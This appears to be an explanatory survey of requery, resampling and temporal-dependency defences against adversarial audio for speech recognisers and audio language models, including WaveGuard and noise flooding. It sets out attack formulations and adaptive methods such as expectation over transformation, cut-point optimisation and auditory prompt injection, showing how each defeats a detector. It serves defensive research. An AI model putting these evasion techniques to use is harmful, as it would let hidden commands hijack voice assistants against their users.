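# Requery and randomised-resampling defences against adversarial audio, and when they fail

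## How adversarial audio works and what a repeated query can reveal

Adversarial audio is sound deliberately altered to make a speech model give a wrong output, often one the attacker chose, while listeners notice little or nothing. The attacker adds a second signal, the perturbation, to an ordinary recording. A voice assistant that receives the words "how are you" may then act on "open the door". Researchers first studied this weakness mainly in image classifiers, but it also affects speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and the newer audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text or speech.

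Some defences against adversarial audio query the model again before the system acts on a recording. This requery uses a changed copy of the recording or a new recording, and the system checks whether the answers agree. The approach usually needs no retraining, works with almost any model and catches many published attacks. It is much less clear how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

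### From waveform to transcript, and from waveform to answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a three-second command contains 48,000. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that cuts the list into 50 frames a second and records which frequencies are strong in each frame. A neural network processes the frames in order and, for each one, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. A decoder then searches for the most probable text, merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks, so that the frame-by-frame output "aab--b" (with a dash for each blank) becomes "abb".

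Current recognisers keep the front of this chain and put a language model at the end. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes one from Alibaba. This recogniser measures 128 frequency bands per frame. Its encoder, the network that turns sound into internal vectors, then shortens the sequence eightfold to 12.5 vectors a second. A small network called the projector maps these vectors into the input space of a language model, which writes the transcript.

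An audio language model is built in much the same way, except that it receives an instruction along with the sound. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as finding the output y with the highest probability P(y | Enc(x), prompt), where Enc(x) is the encoded sound and prompt is the written instruction. The encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni represents sound at 6.25 vectors a second, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). One part of that model generates text, and another generates speech from the first part's internal representations. Other models convert sound into discrete tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, before the language model receives it. In each design, the sound and the user's words end up in the same input, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish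 material it should analyse from instructions it should follow.

### How a small perturbation steers the model

Nearly every step from samples to probabilities is a smooth calculation, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute a gradient. For each of the 48,000 samples, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change would make the wanted output more likely. Each change has little effect alone, but thousands of changes that all favour the wanted output have a large combined effect.

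Carlini and Wagner turned this into a search. They looked for a perturbation δ that makes the following sum small:

size of δ + c × loss(x + δ, target phrase)

The loss measures how far the model is from transcribing the recording x as the target phrase, and the constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to quietness. One step along the gradient was not enough to reach a chosen phrase, so their program took up to 5,000 steps. They tried it on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong target phrases for each. Every attempt produced a transcript that matched the target exactly. Each example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time. This attack became the usual first test for defences of speech recognisers.

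These experiments measure loudness in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of amplitudes, so 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 decibels is about a factor of two. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, with most between −15 and −45. At −31 decibels, the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. Hiding speech, so that DeepSpeech transcribed nothing, took a perturbation below −45 decibels, while making classical music transcribe as a sentence took −20 on average.

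Many later papers reverse the sign and report a signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower number means a louder perturbation. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) defines it as 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖), which compares the overall strength of the audio and the perturbation instead of their peaks. The two conventions are closely related, but one should not subtract a figure in one from a figure in the other.

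A targeted attack tries to produce one particular output, while an untargeted attack only has to prevent the correct one. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the targeted attacker as minimising the loss towards the chosen output and the untargeted attacker as maximising the loss towards the true output, both under a limit on the perturbation's size. Targeted attacks are more demanding, so they typically need a slightly louder perturbation.

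Either kind can also be universal, meaning that the attacker computes a single perturbation in advance and it works on recordings the attacker has never had. Ma and colleagues trained a fixed 3.2-second segment to go before any speech and make Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Alibaba model, return an empty output. This worked on practically every recording in their test set, but a 0.64-second segment worked on none.

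The attacker of an audio language model may be someone other than its user. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed a third party who can tamper with a song or a meeting recording but does not know what the user will ask about it. They trained each perturbation over many possible user requests and shaped it to resemble room echo. Across 13 models, the perturbations produced the attacker's chosen misbehaviour, such as refusing the request or misusing a tool, in 79% to 96% of cases on average, with user requests not used in training. Perturbations made on openly available models also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, though less consistently.

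A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should block. In the simplest audio version, a person or a synthetic voice speaks a cleverly worded request that anyone can hear. The attack doesn't depend on fragile noise, so a filtered copy, a noisy copy and a second recording all carry the same words, and the model may well give the same harmful answer to each. A check for agreement would then miss the attack. Some jailbreaks do rely on an optimised perturbation, which a requery may disrupt. Whether a requery can help depends on whether the attack relies on its words or on a perturbation, whatever its purpose.

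### The instability hypothesis

These defences all rely on the hypothesis, stated in *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), that small changes to an adversarial input often change the model's output a lot, while small changes to ordinary speech usually leave it the same.

There is a good geometric reason to expect random noise to disrupt adversarial audio. We can picture all possible recordings as points in a space, divided into regions that share a transcript. An attack that minimises the loudness of its perturbation stops soon after crossing into the target region, leaving the recording so close to the border that a small random change will often move it back out. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives this explanation for the noise-sensitivity of such examples in image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner reported the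 same behaviour in audio, where random noise too quiet to disturb the transcripts of normal recordings removed the attacker's phrase.

But the same 2018 paper contains the main objection. Carlini and Wagner optimised a perturbation to survive random noise at −30 decibels, and the result was only about 10 decibels louder than before, or roughly three times the amplitude. A perturbation that survived MP3 compression was about 15 decibels louder, or between five and six times the amplitude. So the fragility results from searching for the quietest possible perturbation, and an attacker willing to be a little louder can find a stable one. Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that the oddities of standard attacks will reveal all adversarial inputs.

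Universal perturbations are another reason for caution, because training one over many recordings already requires some stability. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) compared universal perturbations with ones made for a single recording. The universal ones generally succeeded less often, but on one model, Qwen-Audio, they succeeded more often, 90% against 82.5% on one of two measures. The paper suggests this is because audio language models choose their words partly at random, and a perturbation made for one recording may work only with the random choices that came up during the search.

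### The general procedure

Almost every defence in the family follows the same steps.

1. Make k further versions of the input.
2. Run the model on each version, and usually on the original as well.
3. Measure how far the outputs disagree.
4. Compare the disagreement with a threshold set in advance.
5. Reject the input if it is over the threshold, or ask the user to speak again. Some defences skip the threshold and combine the outputs by vote.

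With one extra version, steps 3 and 4 reduce to a single inequality. The system flags a recording x whenever d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t, where C(x) is the transcript of x, g is the change made to the recording, d measures how much two texts differ, and t is the threshold.

Designs differ most in step 1. The least demanding form is a transformed copy, in which the system filters, compresses or resamples the recording once, as WaveGuard does. An attacker who knows the transformation can prepare for it exactly. A second form uses many copies, each with fresh random noise, so the attacker can know in advance only the range of possible changes. Olivier and Raj use this form and combine the transcripts by a vote on the words. The third form is a new recording, which *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) has the system request only when a filter has flagged the first. Unlike the copies, which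 all derive from the sound the attacker influenced, a new utterance adds evidence from outside that sound. If the interference is still present in the room, though, the second recording will contain it too.

Step 3 is straightforward for a recogniser but harder for an audio language model. A recogniser's transcripts of the same sentence should match almost letter for letter, whereas two good answers to the same question may share no phrases. A model that samples its words can also answer differently even when the input is the same. A check on such a model has to measure disagreement beyond this ordinary variation, or compare something other than the words.

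Computation grows with k because each version needs its own pass through the model. A defence with sixteen copies does about seventeen times the work of an undefended system if it also runs the original. If the passes run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one plus the time to make the copy. If they run one after another, the times add up. Hussain and colleagues measured 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe a recording on an ordinary processor, and 0.15 seconds to lower and restore the sampling rate. One extra version therefore brings the wait to about 2.7 seconds in parallel and 5.2 in sequence. Current hardware is far quicker, but the proportions still hold. Asking the user for a new recording instead needs little computing but takes their time and patience.

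### Error rates, thresholds and the rarity of attacks

The usual measure of disagreement between transcripts is the character error rate, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by text length. Hussain and colleagues use the length of the longer text. The word error rate is the same calculation with whole words.

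In an invented example, a speaker says "how are you", and a perturbation makes the recogniser transcribe it as "open the door". The system then filters the recording, which stops the perturbation from working, and the second transcript reads "how are you". The two transcripts differ by 9 edits, and the longer one has 13 characters including spaces, so the character error rate is 9/13, or 0.69. An unperturbed recording might give "turn on the light" at first and "turn on the lights" after filtering, which is one edit in 18 characters, or 0.06. A threshold of 0.3 separates the two cases.

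It would also pass a pair like "turn on the light" and "turn off the light", which differ by 2 edits in 18 characters, or 0.11. The rate counts character edits regardless of meaning, so an attacker who needs to change only one short word has an advantage.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

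By this measure, the instability hypothesis does poorly on audio language models. Chen and colleagues applied four of WaveGuard's transformations to their echo-like perturbations and compared the model's internal scores before and after. All four AUCs were below 0.6. They suggest that the transformations fail to remove this kind of perturbation and that the scores are too unsteady to compare. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.85. The hypothesis may still be partly true for these models, but detection was much weaker than the near-perfect detection Hussain and colleagues reported on older recognisers against attackers unaware of the defence.

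When attacks are rare, even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 commands, of which 10 are adversarial, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will catch about 10 attacks but also flag about 10,000 of the other 999,990 commands, so only around one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

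Published tests rarely address that question. WaveGuard's main test used 100 recordings and an adversarial version of each, so half of its inputs were attacks, and 100 benign recordings are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.001%. In Chen and colleagues' token-hiding test, the best equal error rate (the rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally likely) was 0.21, which would mean about 210,000 false alarms on a million benign commands.

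This arithmetic affects what a system should do in step 5. Refusing 10,000 honest users to stop ten attacks is hard to defend for a lamp or a music player, though a bank might accept it for transfers. Asking them to repeat themselves is a nuisance, but acceptable for most products. A vote raises no alarms, but it adds mistakes to the transcripts of ordinary speech.

### Attackers who know the defence

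The easiest attacker to stop treats the model as if it had no defence. Tramèr and colleagues regard success against such an attacker as a sanity check and recommend moving those results to the appendix. The serious test is against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further separates black-box attackers who receive the model's probability scores from those who receive only its final answer. When a defence is random, a white-box attacker knows the range of random changes it may make but not which ones it will draw next.

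Designers have to act as adaptive attackers to find out how well their own defence works. They can easily fool themselves, because gradient attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described how defences spoil the gradient, by design or by accident, and what an evaluator can do about it. Two of its remedies matter for requery defences.

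Expectation over transformation is a method for attacking systems that change their input at random on every query. A gradient computed for one random change may be useless against the next, so the evaluator draws many random changes, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. This works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. The resulting perturbation succeeds across most of the draws, so the attacker doesn't need to predict them. Olivier and Raj averaged 16 gradients per step when they tested their own defence.

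The other remedy deals with processing steps that have no useful gradient, such as MP3 compression or rounding each sample to a coarser scale. With rounding, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, but occasionally shifts it by a whole increment. The evaluator runs the real step when computing the model's output, but uses a smooth stand-in when working backwards to the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, as compression and noise removal should, the simplest stand-in returns the input unchanged. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out over many iterations. Carlini and Wagner made their MP3-proof examples this way.

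Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine image defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven depended on spoiled gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random, which closely resembles the use of random copies in audio defences. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and judged an attack over all the random choices computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over those choices reduced the accuracy to zero.

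A later case is even more relevant to requery because the defence checked for consistency under noise. The detector compared an image classifier's scores on an image with its scores on noisy copies, and reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it relied on two signs of an attack. Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation produce images whose scores change easily under noise, and attacks that push as hard as they can produce images with abnormally high confidence scores. They aimed between these extremes by perturbing images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%. A heavier version of the defence, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of extra passes per image, caught only 10%. When they also averaged over the noise, a method called expectation over transformation, the detector caught none. Averaging alone,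 without matching the scores, had not been enough to defeat the defence, so testing a defence only against expectation over transformation is not sufficient.

These results are for images, and the numbers may not all transfer to speech recognisers, which are more complicated. Still, the pattern has held in newer settings. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences for text language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

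A random or repeated check can still be useful if it forces the attacker to make the perturbation louder. An attacker with no limit on loudness can always succeed, if only by drowning out the speaker with the desired command. Athalye and colleagues use this to test evaluations, since an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty. An audio defence is therefore best judged by the signal-to-noise ratio at which an adaptive attacker starts to succeed, and by whether people in the room would notice a perturbation that loud.

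## Comparing a recording with its own beginning (temporal dependency)

Adversarial audio can be detected by transcribing the beginning of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector this way and reported that it resisted every adaptive attack they considered. In 2020 a better attack defeated it with almost no extra loudness.

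### How the check works

The system transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes only the first fraction k of it. It shortens the full transcript to the length of the partial one and measures how much the two differ, usually by word error rate. If the difference is large, the system flags the recording as adversarial. The method is named after the temporal dependency of speech, the relation between each stretch of sound and what comes before and after it.

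One of the paper's examples is a recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home". With k at one half, the first part was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six was wrong, probably because the cut fell inside that word. Carlini and Wagner's attack then made a full recording transcribe as "this is an adversarial example". The first half of that recording was transcribed as "thes on adequate", which shares no words with the full transcript.

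The difference arises because the attack's loss measures only the full transcript, so nothing in the search favours a perturbation whose first half produces the first half of the phrase. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in these tests, also processes a recording in both directions, so the letters it assigns to the opening frames depend partly on the sound at the end. Removing the end therefore removes part of what made the perturbation work. Ordinary speech is affected less because the sound of a word is mostly enough to identify it.

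The cut leaves the remaining samples unchanged, unlike filtering or added noise, and the system still acts on the full transcript, so ordinary users lose nothing unless there is a false alarm. At k = 1/2, the check adds roughly half a pass through the model. But the recording has to be long enough to cut. Yang and colleagues did not try the detector on one-second recordings of single words such as "stop" and "go", where they saw no obvious temporal dependency to use. This excludes some commands people give to voice assistants.

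### Scores against attackers unaware of the check

Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector reached an AUC of 0.936 on recordings from Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The recordings averaged about four seconds. Moving the cut made little difference, with the LibriSpeech score staying between 0.930 and 0.955 at five values of k from 1/2 to 5/6. Counting characters instead of words raised the best result to 0.969. A small neural network that Yang and colleagues trained to separate the two kinds of recording scored only 0.712 and 0.645. The detector also flagged every example they tested from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in pop songs.

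*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) later repeated the test on seven newer recognisers in four languages. The average AUC against the same attack was 0.95, ranging from 0.86 to 0.99 across recognisers. So the original result was not specific to DeepSpeech, at least for attackers who ignore the detector.

Yang and colleagues also tested four simple input transformations, which did worse. They rounded the samples to a coarser scale, smoothed them, halved and restored the sampling rate, or passed the sound through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The autoencoder raised the word error rate on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings from 3% to 30% and left it at 99% on adversarial ones. Rounding to multiples of 256 looked much better, cutting the error rate on adversarial recordings from over 100% to 29% while hardly affecting accuracy on ordinary speech.

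Then they attacked the other three transformations with knowledge of how each worked, and succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, but the attacks had to be louder. On LibriSpeech, the average perturbation rose from −36 decibels relative to the recording to between −21 and −26 for smoothing and resampling, and to −11 for rounding. The increase for rounding was 25 decibels, or about 18 times the amplitude. This put the perturbation outside the range from −15 to −45 that they call tolerable to the ear, so rounding failed only against a perturbation that people would have had a fair chance of noticing. However, their attack on rounding scaled the perturbation by the rounding step, which may have made it louder than necessary.

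### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues made three attempts to defeat their detector. In the first, they perturbed only the part before the cut. This produced the target phrase for 2% of recordings, because the unperturbed speech still appeared in the transcript, as in "this is an adversarial losin ver". In the second, they perturbed the two parts separately and joined them. Each part was transcribed as intended on its own, but the joined recording was not: "this is an" and "adversarial example" became "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift". Neither method reliably fooled the recogniser, so these two attempts barely tested the detector.

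The third attempt was the serious one. It searched for a single perturbation δ that satisfied the recogniser and the detector together, by making this sum small:

size of δ + c × [loss(x + δ, t) + loss((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)]

Here t is the target phrase, and the subscript k means the first part of the recording or of the phrase. When attacker and detector used the same cut point, this worked fairly well, and the AUC fell to about 0.6. When the detector cut somewhere else, the AUC went back above 0.9. The natural response was to keep the attacker guessing, so Yang and colleagues had the detector draw k at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each recording. They also let the attacker prepare for several cut points at once. These are the resulting AUCs, by word error rate:

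| Cut points the attacker prepared for | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.873 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version appears robust in all cases. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the random detector's score drops with every cut point the attacker adds. Moreover, these attackers prepared only for fixed cut points at one half or later, while half of the detector's random draws fall before one half.

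Only the last row covers the whole range, and its result is strange. An attacker who optimised against exactly the cuts the detector would make did worse than one who optimised against five points that covered only half the range. A faulty attack search would explain this at least as well as a robust detector.

### The 2020 break

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences, including this detector, the only one that did not concern images. They too suspected a faulty search, because the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. This made them confident that the evaluation contained an error. They suspected that the error came from the underlying attack program, which is hard to debug and tightens its loudness limit after each success. Nobody could confirm this because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

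The new attack used essentially the same sum as the third attempt, implemented more carefully. At each step, the program transcribed the beginning of the perturbed recording, counted the characters and used that many characters from the start of the target phrase as the target for the beginning. Using the start of the current full transcript instead would have made the two losses conflict, since that transcript remains wrong for much of the search. The program lowered the loudness limit only after the full transcript matched the target phrase and the partial transcript exactly matched the start of that phrase. To handle the random cut, it required success at k = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 simultaneously.

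This attack had no loudness limit and, as expected, fooled both the recogniser and the detector in 100% of cases, so the important result is how loud the perturbation had to be. Its largest change to any sample had a median of 46 on a 16-bit scale with 65,536 possible values, compared with 41 without the detector. The difference is 12% in amplitude, or about 1 decibel. Rounding had forced Yang and colleagues' own attackers to make the perturbation 25 decibels louder, although some of that gap may come from a less efficient attack. On these figures, the detector, which had seemed to resist adaptive attacks, was a much smaller obstacle than rounding, which had failed as a defence.

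Tramèr and colleagues found that passing at the three chosen points was enough to pass at the values between them. No cut between 0.2 and 0.8 is more than 0.125 away from one of the three, which is half a second in a four-second recording. Moving the cut by that much lengthens or shortens the start of the target phrase by a few letters, so the attacker has to meet almost the same requirement at neighbouring cuts, even though the detector can choose from infinitely many.

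So a random choice adds little when the options form a small, smooth set. The attacker did not need expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random draws, because three fixed cases covered the range. Tramèr and colleagues conclude more broadly that defences without a principled use of randomness rarely benefit from adding some. Randomness would help here only if an attack prepared for one draw failed on most of the others.

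### Attacks that pass without aiming at the detector

Some attacks get past the check because of how they alter the sound, even when the attacker's search doesn't account for the check. The clearest case is the Kenansville attack, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). Its purpose is to help dissidents evade automatic transcription of phone calls, so any wrong transcript will do. The attack splits a recording into its component frequencies, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest, without using gradients or adding optimised noise. People can still follow the speech, but recognisers depend on some of the discarded frequencies.

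Abdullah and colleagues ran the detector on Google's speech service with k set to one half, using 266 altered recordings and 534 ordinary ones. They assumed the attacker did not know about the detector. The AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. About 20% of the altered recordings had produced no text, whether whole or cut, and the researchers removed them before computing the AUC. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so keeping these recordings would have lowered the AUC further.

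This is probably because the damage is spread through the recording. The recogniser makes much the same errors in the first half whether or not the second half follows, and two consistent transcripts pass the test even if both are wrong. Measuring their agreement helps detect an attack only when cutting the recording disrupts the attack.

Pizarro and colleagues got a higher average AUC against Kenansville, 0.78, but they used different recognisers and their own setting for the attack's strength, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Against two other untargeted attacks, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.55. They also looked for thresholds that would catch at least half of the attacks with at most 1% false alarms. For the three untargeted attacks, such thresholds often did not exist, and the detector flagged 52% of ordinary recordings on average. For targeted attacks the figure was 3%, which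 is still too many where attacks are rare.

Targeted attacks can also pass this test. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, limited the perturbation at each sample to a fixed share of the original signal, so that pauses stayed quiet and the waveform kept its shape. When one of their recordings was transcribed as "transfer to bob ten dollars", its first half was transcribed as "transfer to bob". The detection AUC was 0.524 with k at one half and up to 0.77 at other cut points. They compared this with the 0.930 that Yang and colleagues had measured on DeepSpeech, but they attacked a different recogniser, Wav2letter+, so the attack may not account for the whole drop. *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (Liu and Ditzler, 2020) controlled the dependency explicitly during the search for a perturbation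 and also reported much lower detectability.

Detection also depends on where the perturbation sits in the recording. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) tested the random-cut detector on two attacks. The detector had an AUC of 1 on one attack but only 0.68 on the other, whose perturbation usually occupies only a small piece of the recording, because a cut often leaves that piece intact.

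Perturbations built to work on many recognisers did better still. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) trained perturbations on four open recognisers and played them to commercial services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. With the check at k = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all ten test commands still got through on all four services. The test counted a command as successful if any of several recordings worked, which favours the attacker, but a real attacker can also try several recordings.

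*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, still lists the check among the defences for speech recognisers. But *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes detectors for these systems as still vulnerable once an attacker builds the detection rule into the search for adversarial audio.

Audio language models pose a more basic difficulty, because half a question need not produce half of the answer. Chen and colleagues did not try this check on such models. Their nearest equivalent is a test that hides some of the audio tokens, since it also removes part of the sound and compares the model's outputs. Detection was better when they hid a smaller share of the tokens. They attribute this to the model's excessive confidence in adversarial audio, which makes its output less sensitive to missing tokens.

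## WaveGuard, which compares a recording with one transformed copy

The temporal dependency check only shortens a recording, whereas WaveGuard, a detector from 2021, alters the sound slightly and compares the transcripts of the original and one altered copy. The alteration is meant to damage the perturbation more than the speech. When its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, three of its five alterations failed easily. The other two failed only once the perturbation was loud enough to hear.

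### Noise flooding, an earlier detector

If an adversarial recording lies close to the border of its region, it should take less noise to change the model's answer for that recording than for an ordinary one. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this idea to build a detector for a small network that recognises ten single words, such as "yes" and "no". The detector adds quiet random noise and raises it in fixed steps, running the network again each time, until the predicted word changes. The noise level at that point is the flooding score, and a low score marks the recording as adversarial.

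They computed five scores for each recording, one with noise at all frequencies and four with noise confined to different 2,000-hertz bands. Speech carries most of its information at low frequencies, while the perturbations covered the whole range, so each band might provide different information. They then trained a combination of many small decision trees to classify recordings from these scores.

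The test used 900 ordinary recordings and 856 adversarial ones, made by an attack that evolves its perturbation by trial and error instead of following gradients. The detector flagged 93.5% of the adversarial recordings (recall), and 91.8% of the recordings it flagged were adversarial (precision). These figures imply about 70 false alarms among the 900 ordinary recordings, or 8%, which is far too many for a voice assistant. Adding noise at all frequencies did nearly as well on its own, with 89.8% precision and 93.1% recall.

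The method also takes a lot of computation, because every noise level needs another pass through the model. With the tested step size of 50 and a maximum level of, for example, 1,000, the five scores would take up to 100 passes. Rajaratnam and Kalita warned that they had not shown the defence to be secure against more complex attacks. An attacker who knows about the score can push the recording further past the decision boundary, which makes the attack somewhat louder but the answer harder to change. When Pizarro and colleagues later ran noise flooding on newer recognisers, their own detector did better on all but one.

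Rajaratnam, Kalita and another colleague had already tried a simpler method. They compressed or filtered the recording once and checked whether the predicted word changed. A vote among several such transformations reached 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall, which is about as good as noise flooding, and needed only one extra pass per transformation. WaveGuard applies this idea to whole transcripts.

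### Five ways to alter the copy

WaveGuard transcribes the recording and the altered copy, and flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. The copy is used only for this comparison, so its transcript doesn't have to be correct. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, Carlini and Wagner's attack made a spoken sentence transcribe as "browse to evil dot com", and filtering changed this to "srown to withe cot gom". The second transcript is also wrong, but it differs from the first by 10 edits in 22 characters, an error rate of 0.45. The threshold for filtering was 0.32, so WaveGuard would flag the recording. Yang and colleagues had tried similar transformations mainly to restore the original words, which is harder.

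Three of the five transformations are simple signal processing. Resampling lowers the rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and fills in the missing samples by interpolation, which removes nearly everything above 3,000 hertz. Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels. On the 16-bit scale the levels are about 1,000 apart, so a perturbation of 100 changes the rounded value only of samples that were already close to a rounding boundary. Filtering finds the typical centre of the recording's frequencies, C, and turns down everything above 1.5 × C or below 0.1 × C.

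The other two transformations reduce the speech to a compact description and build new sound from it. Mel-spectrogram inversion starts by discarding information:

1. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and works out which frequencies each window contains. Every frequency has a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave begins.
2. It throws away the phases.
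3. It merges the frequencies into 80 bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing: the bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones.
4. It takes the logarithm of each band's strength, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios.

It then works backwards:

5. It undoes the logarithm and spreads the 80 bands over the original frequencies. It can do this only approximately, since many different sounds share the same 80 values.
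6. It estimates the phases. The usual method starts with random ones, builds a waveform, measures the phases of that waveform, combines them with the known strengths and repeats.
7. It converts the strengths and estimated phases into a new waveform.

Hussain and colleagues found that the estimates in steps 5 and 6 distort the sound enough to change the features the recogniser computes. This can disrupt the attacker's perturbation even when the recogniser computes mel features itself, as many do.

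Linear predictive coding uses a model of the voice. The vocal cords, or turbulent air in the case of sounds like "s", produce a source signal, and the throat and mouth shape it by strengthening some frequencies. The model predicts each sample from the 20 before it:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

Here x(n) is the current sample, e(n) is the source signal, and the coefficients a₁ to a₂₀ describe the shape of the throat and mouth. WaveGuard cuts the recording into 25-millisecond windows, each overlapping the next by half. For each window, it uses ordinary linear regression to find the coefficients that minimise the average e(n)². It then replaces the source signal with random noise and runs the noise through the equation to produce new sound. The result resembles a whisper, which keeps the speech sounds but loses the tone of the voice. Because about 20 numbers now represent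 every 200 new samples, a perturbation survives only if it changes those numbers, which describe the speech sounds themselves.

### Results against attackers unaware of WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues made adversarial versions of 100 Common Voice recordings with each of four attacks. Three were targeted attacks, which aimed to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase, such as "hey google cancel my medical appointment". One of these was Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and the other two were attacks on Lingvo, a Google recogniser. One Lingvo attack hides the perturbation beneath sounds that make it hard to hear, and the other optimises it to work under simulated room acoustics. The fourth attack, which some of the same researchers had designed earlier, adds a universal perturbation that makes DeepSpeech mistranscribe speech without aiming for any particular phrase.

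The researchers chose each threshold using 50 other recordings and their adversarial versions. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions when half the inputs are attacks. The times are for an ordinary processor.

| Transformation | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Accuracy, universal attack | Time to make the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 88% | 0.148 s |
| Quantisation | 95–99% | 88% | 0.001 s |
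| Filtering | 99.5–100% | 86% | 0.035 s |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 0.569 s |
| Linear prediction | 100% | 83% | 0.781 s |

The perfect scores mean that WaveGuard raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary recordings, but this doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, 100 recordings would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The universal attack was harder to detect because its transcripts stay closer to the original words, so the transcripts of the recording and its transformed copy differ less. Mel inversion and linear prediction raised no false alarms at the same DeepSpeech thresholds, so their errors on this attack must be misses, about 16 of 100 for mel inversion and 34 of 100 for linear prediction. Some of these misses did little harm, since 19% of the universal perturbations changed less than half of the transcript.

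The attack trained on simulated rooms produces sturdier perturbations, which can get past WaveGuard. After quantisation, one of its recordings was still transcribed as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That differs from the attacker's phrase by 6 edits in 43 characters, or 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.26 for quantisation on Lingvo. WaveGuard with quantisation would therefore have accepted the recording, and a voice assistant might well have cancelled the appointment. Most recordings from this attack did not survive quantisation so well, and the other four transformations detected all of them.

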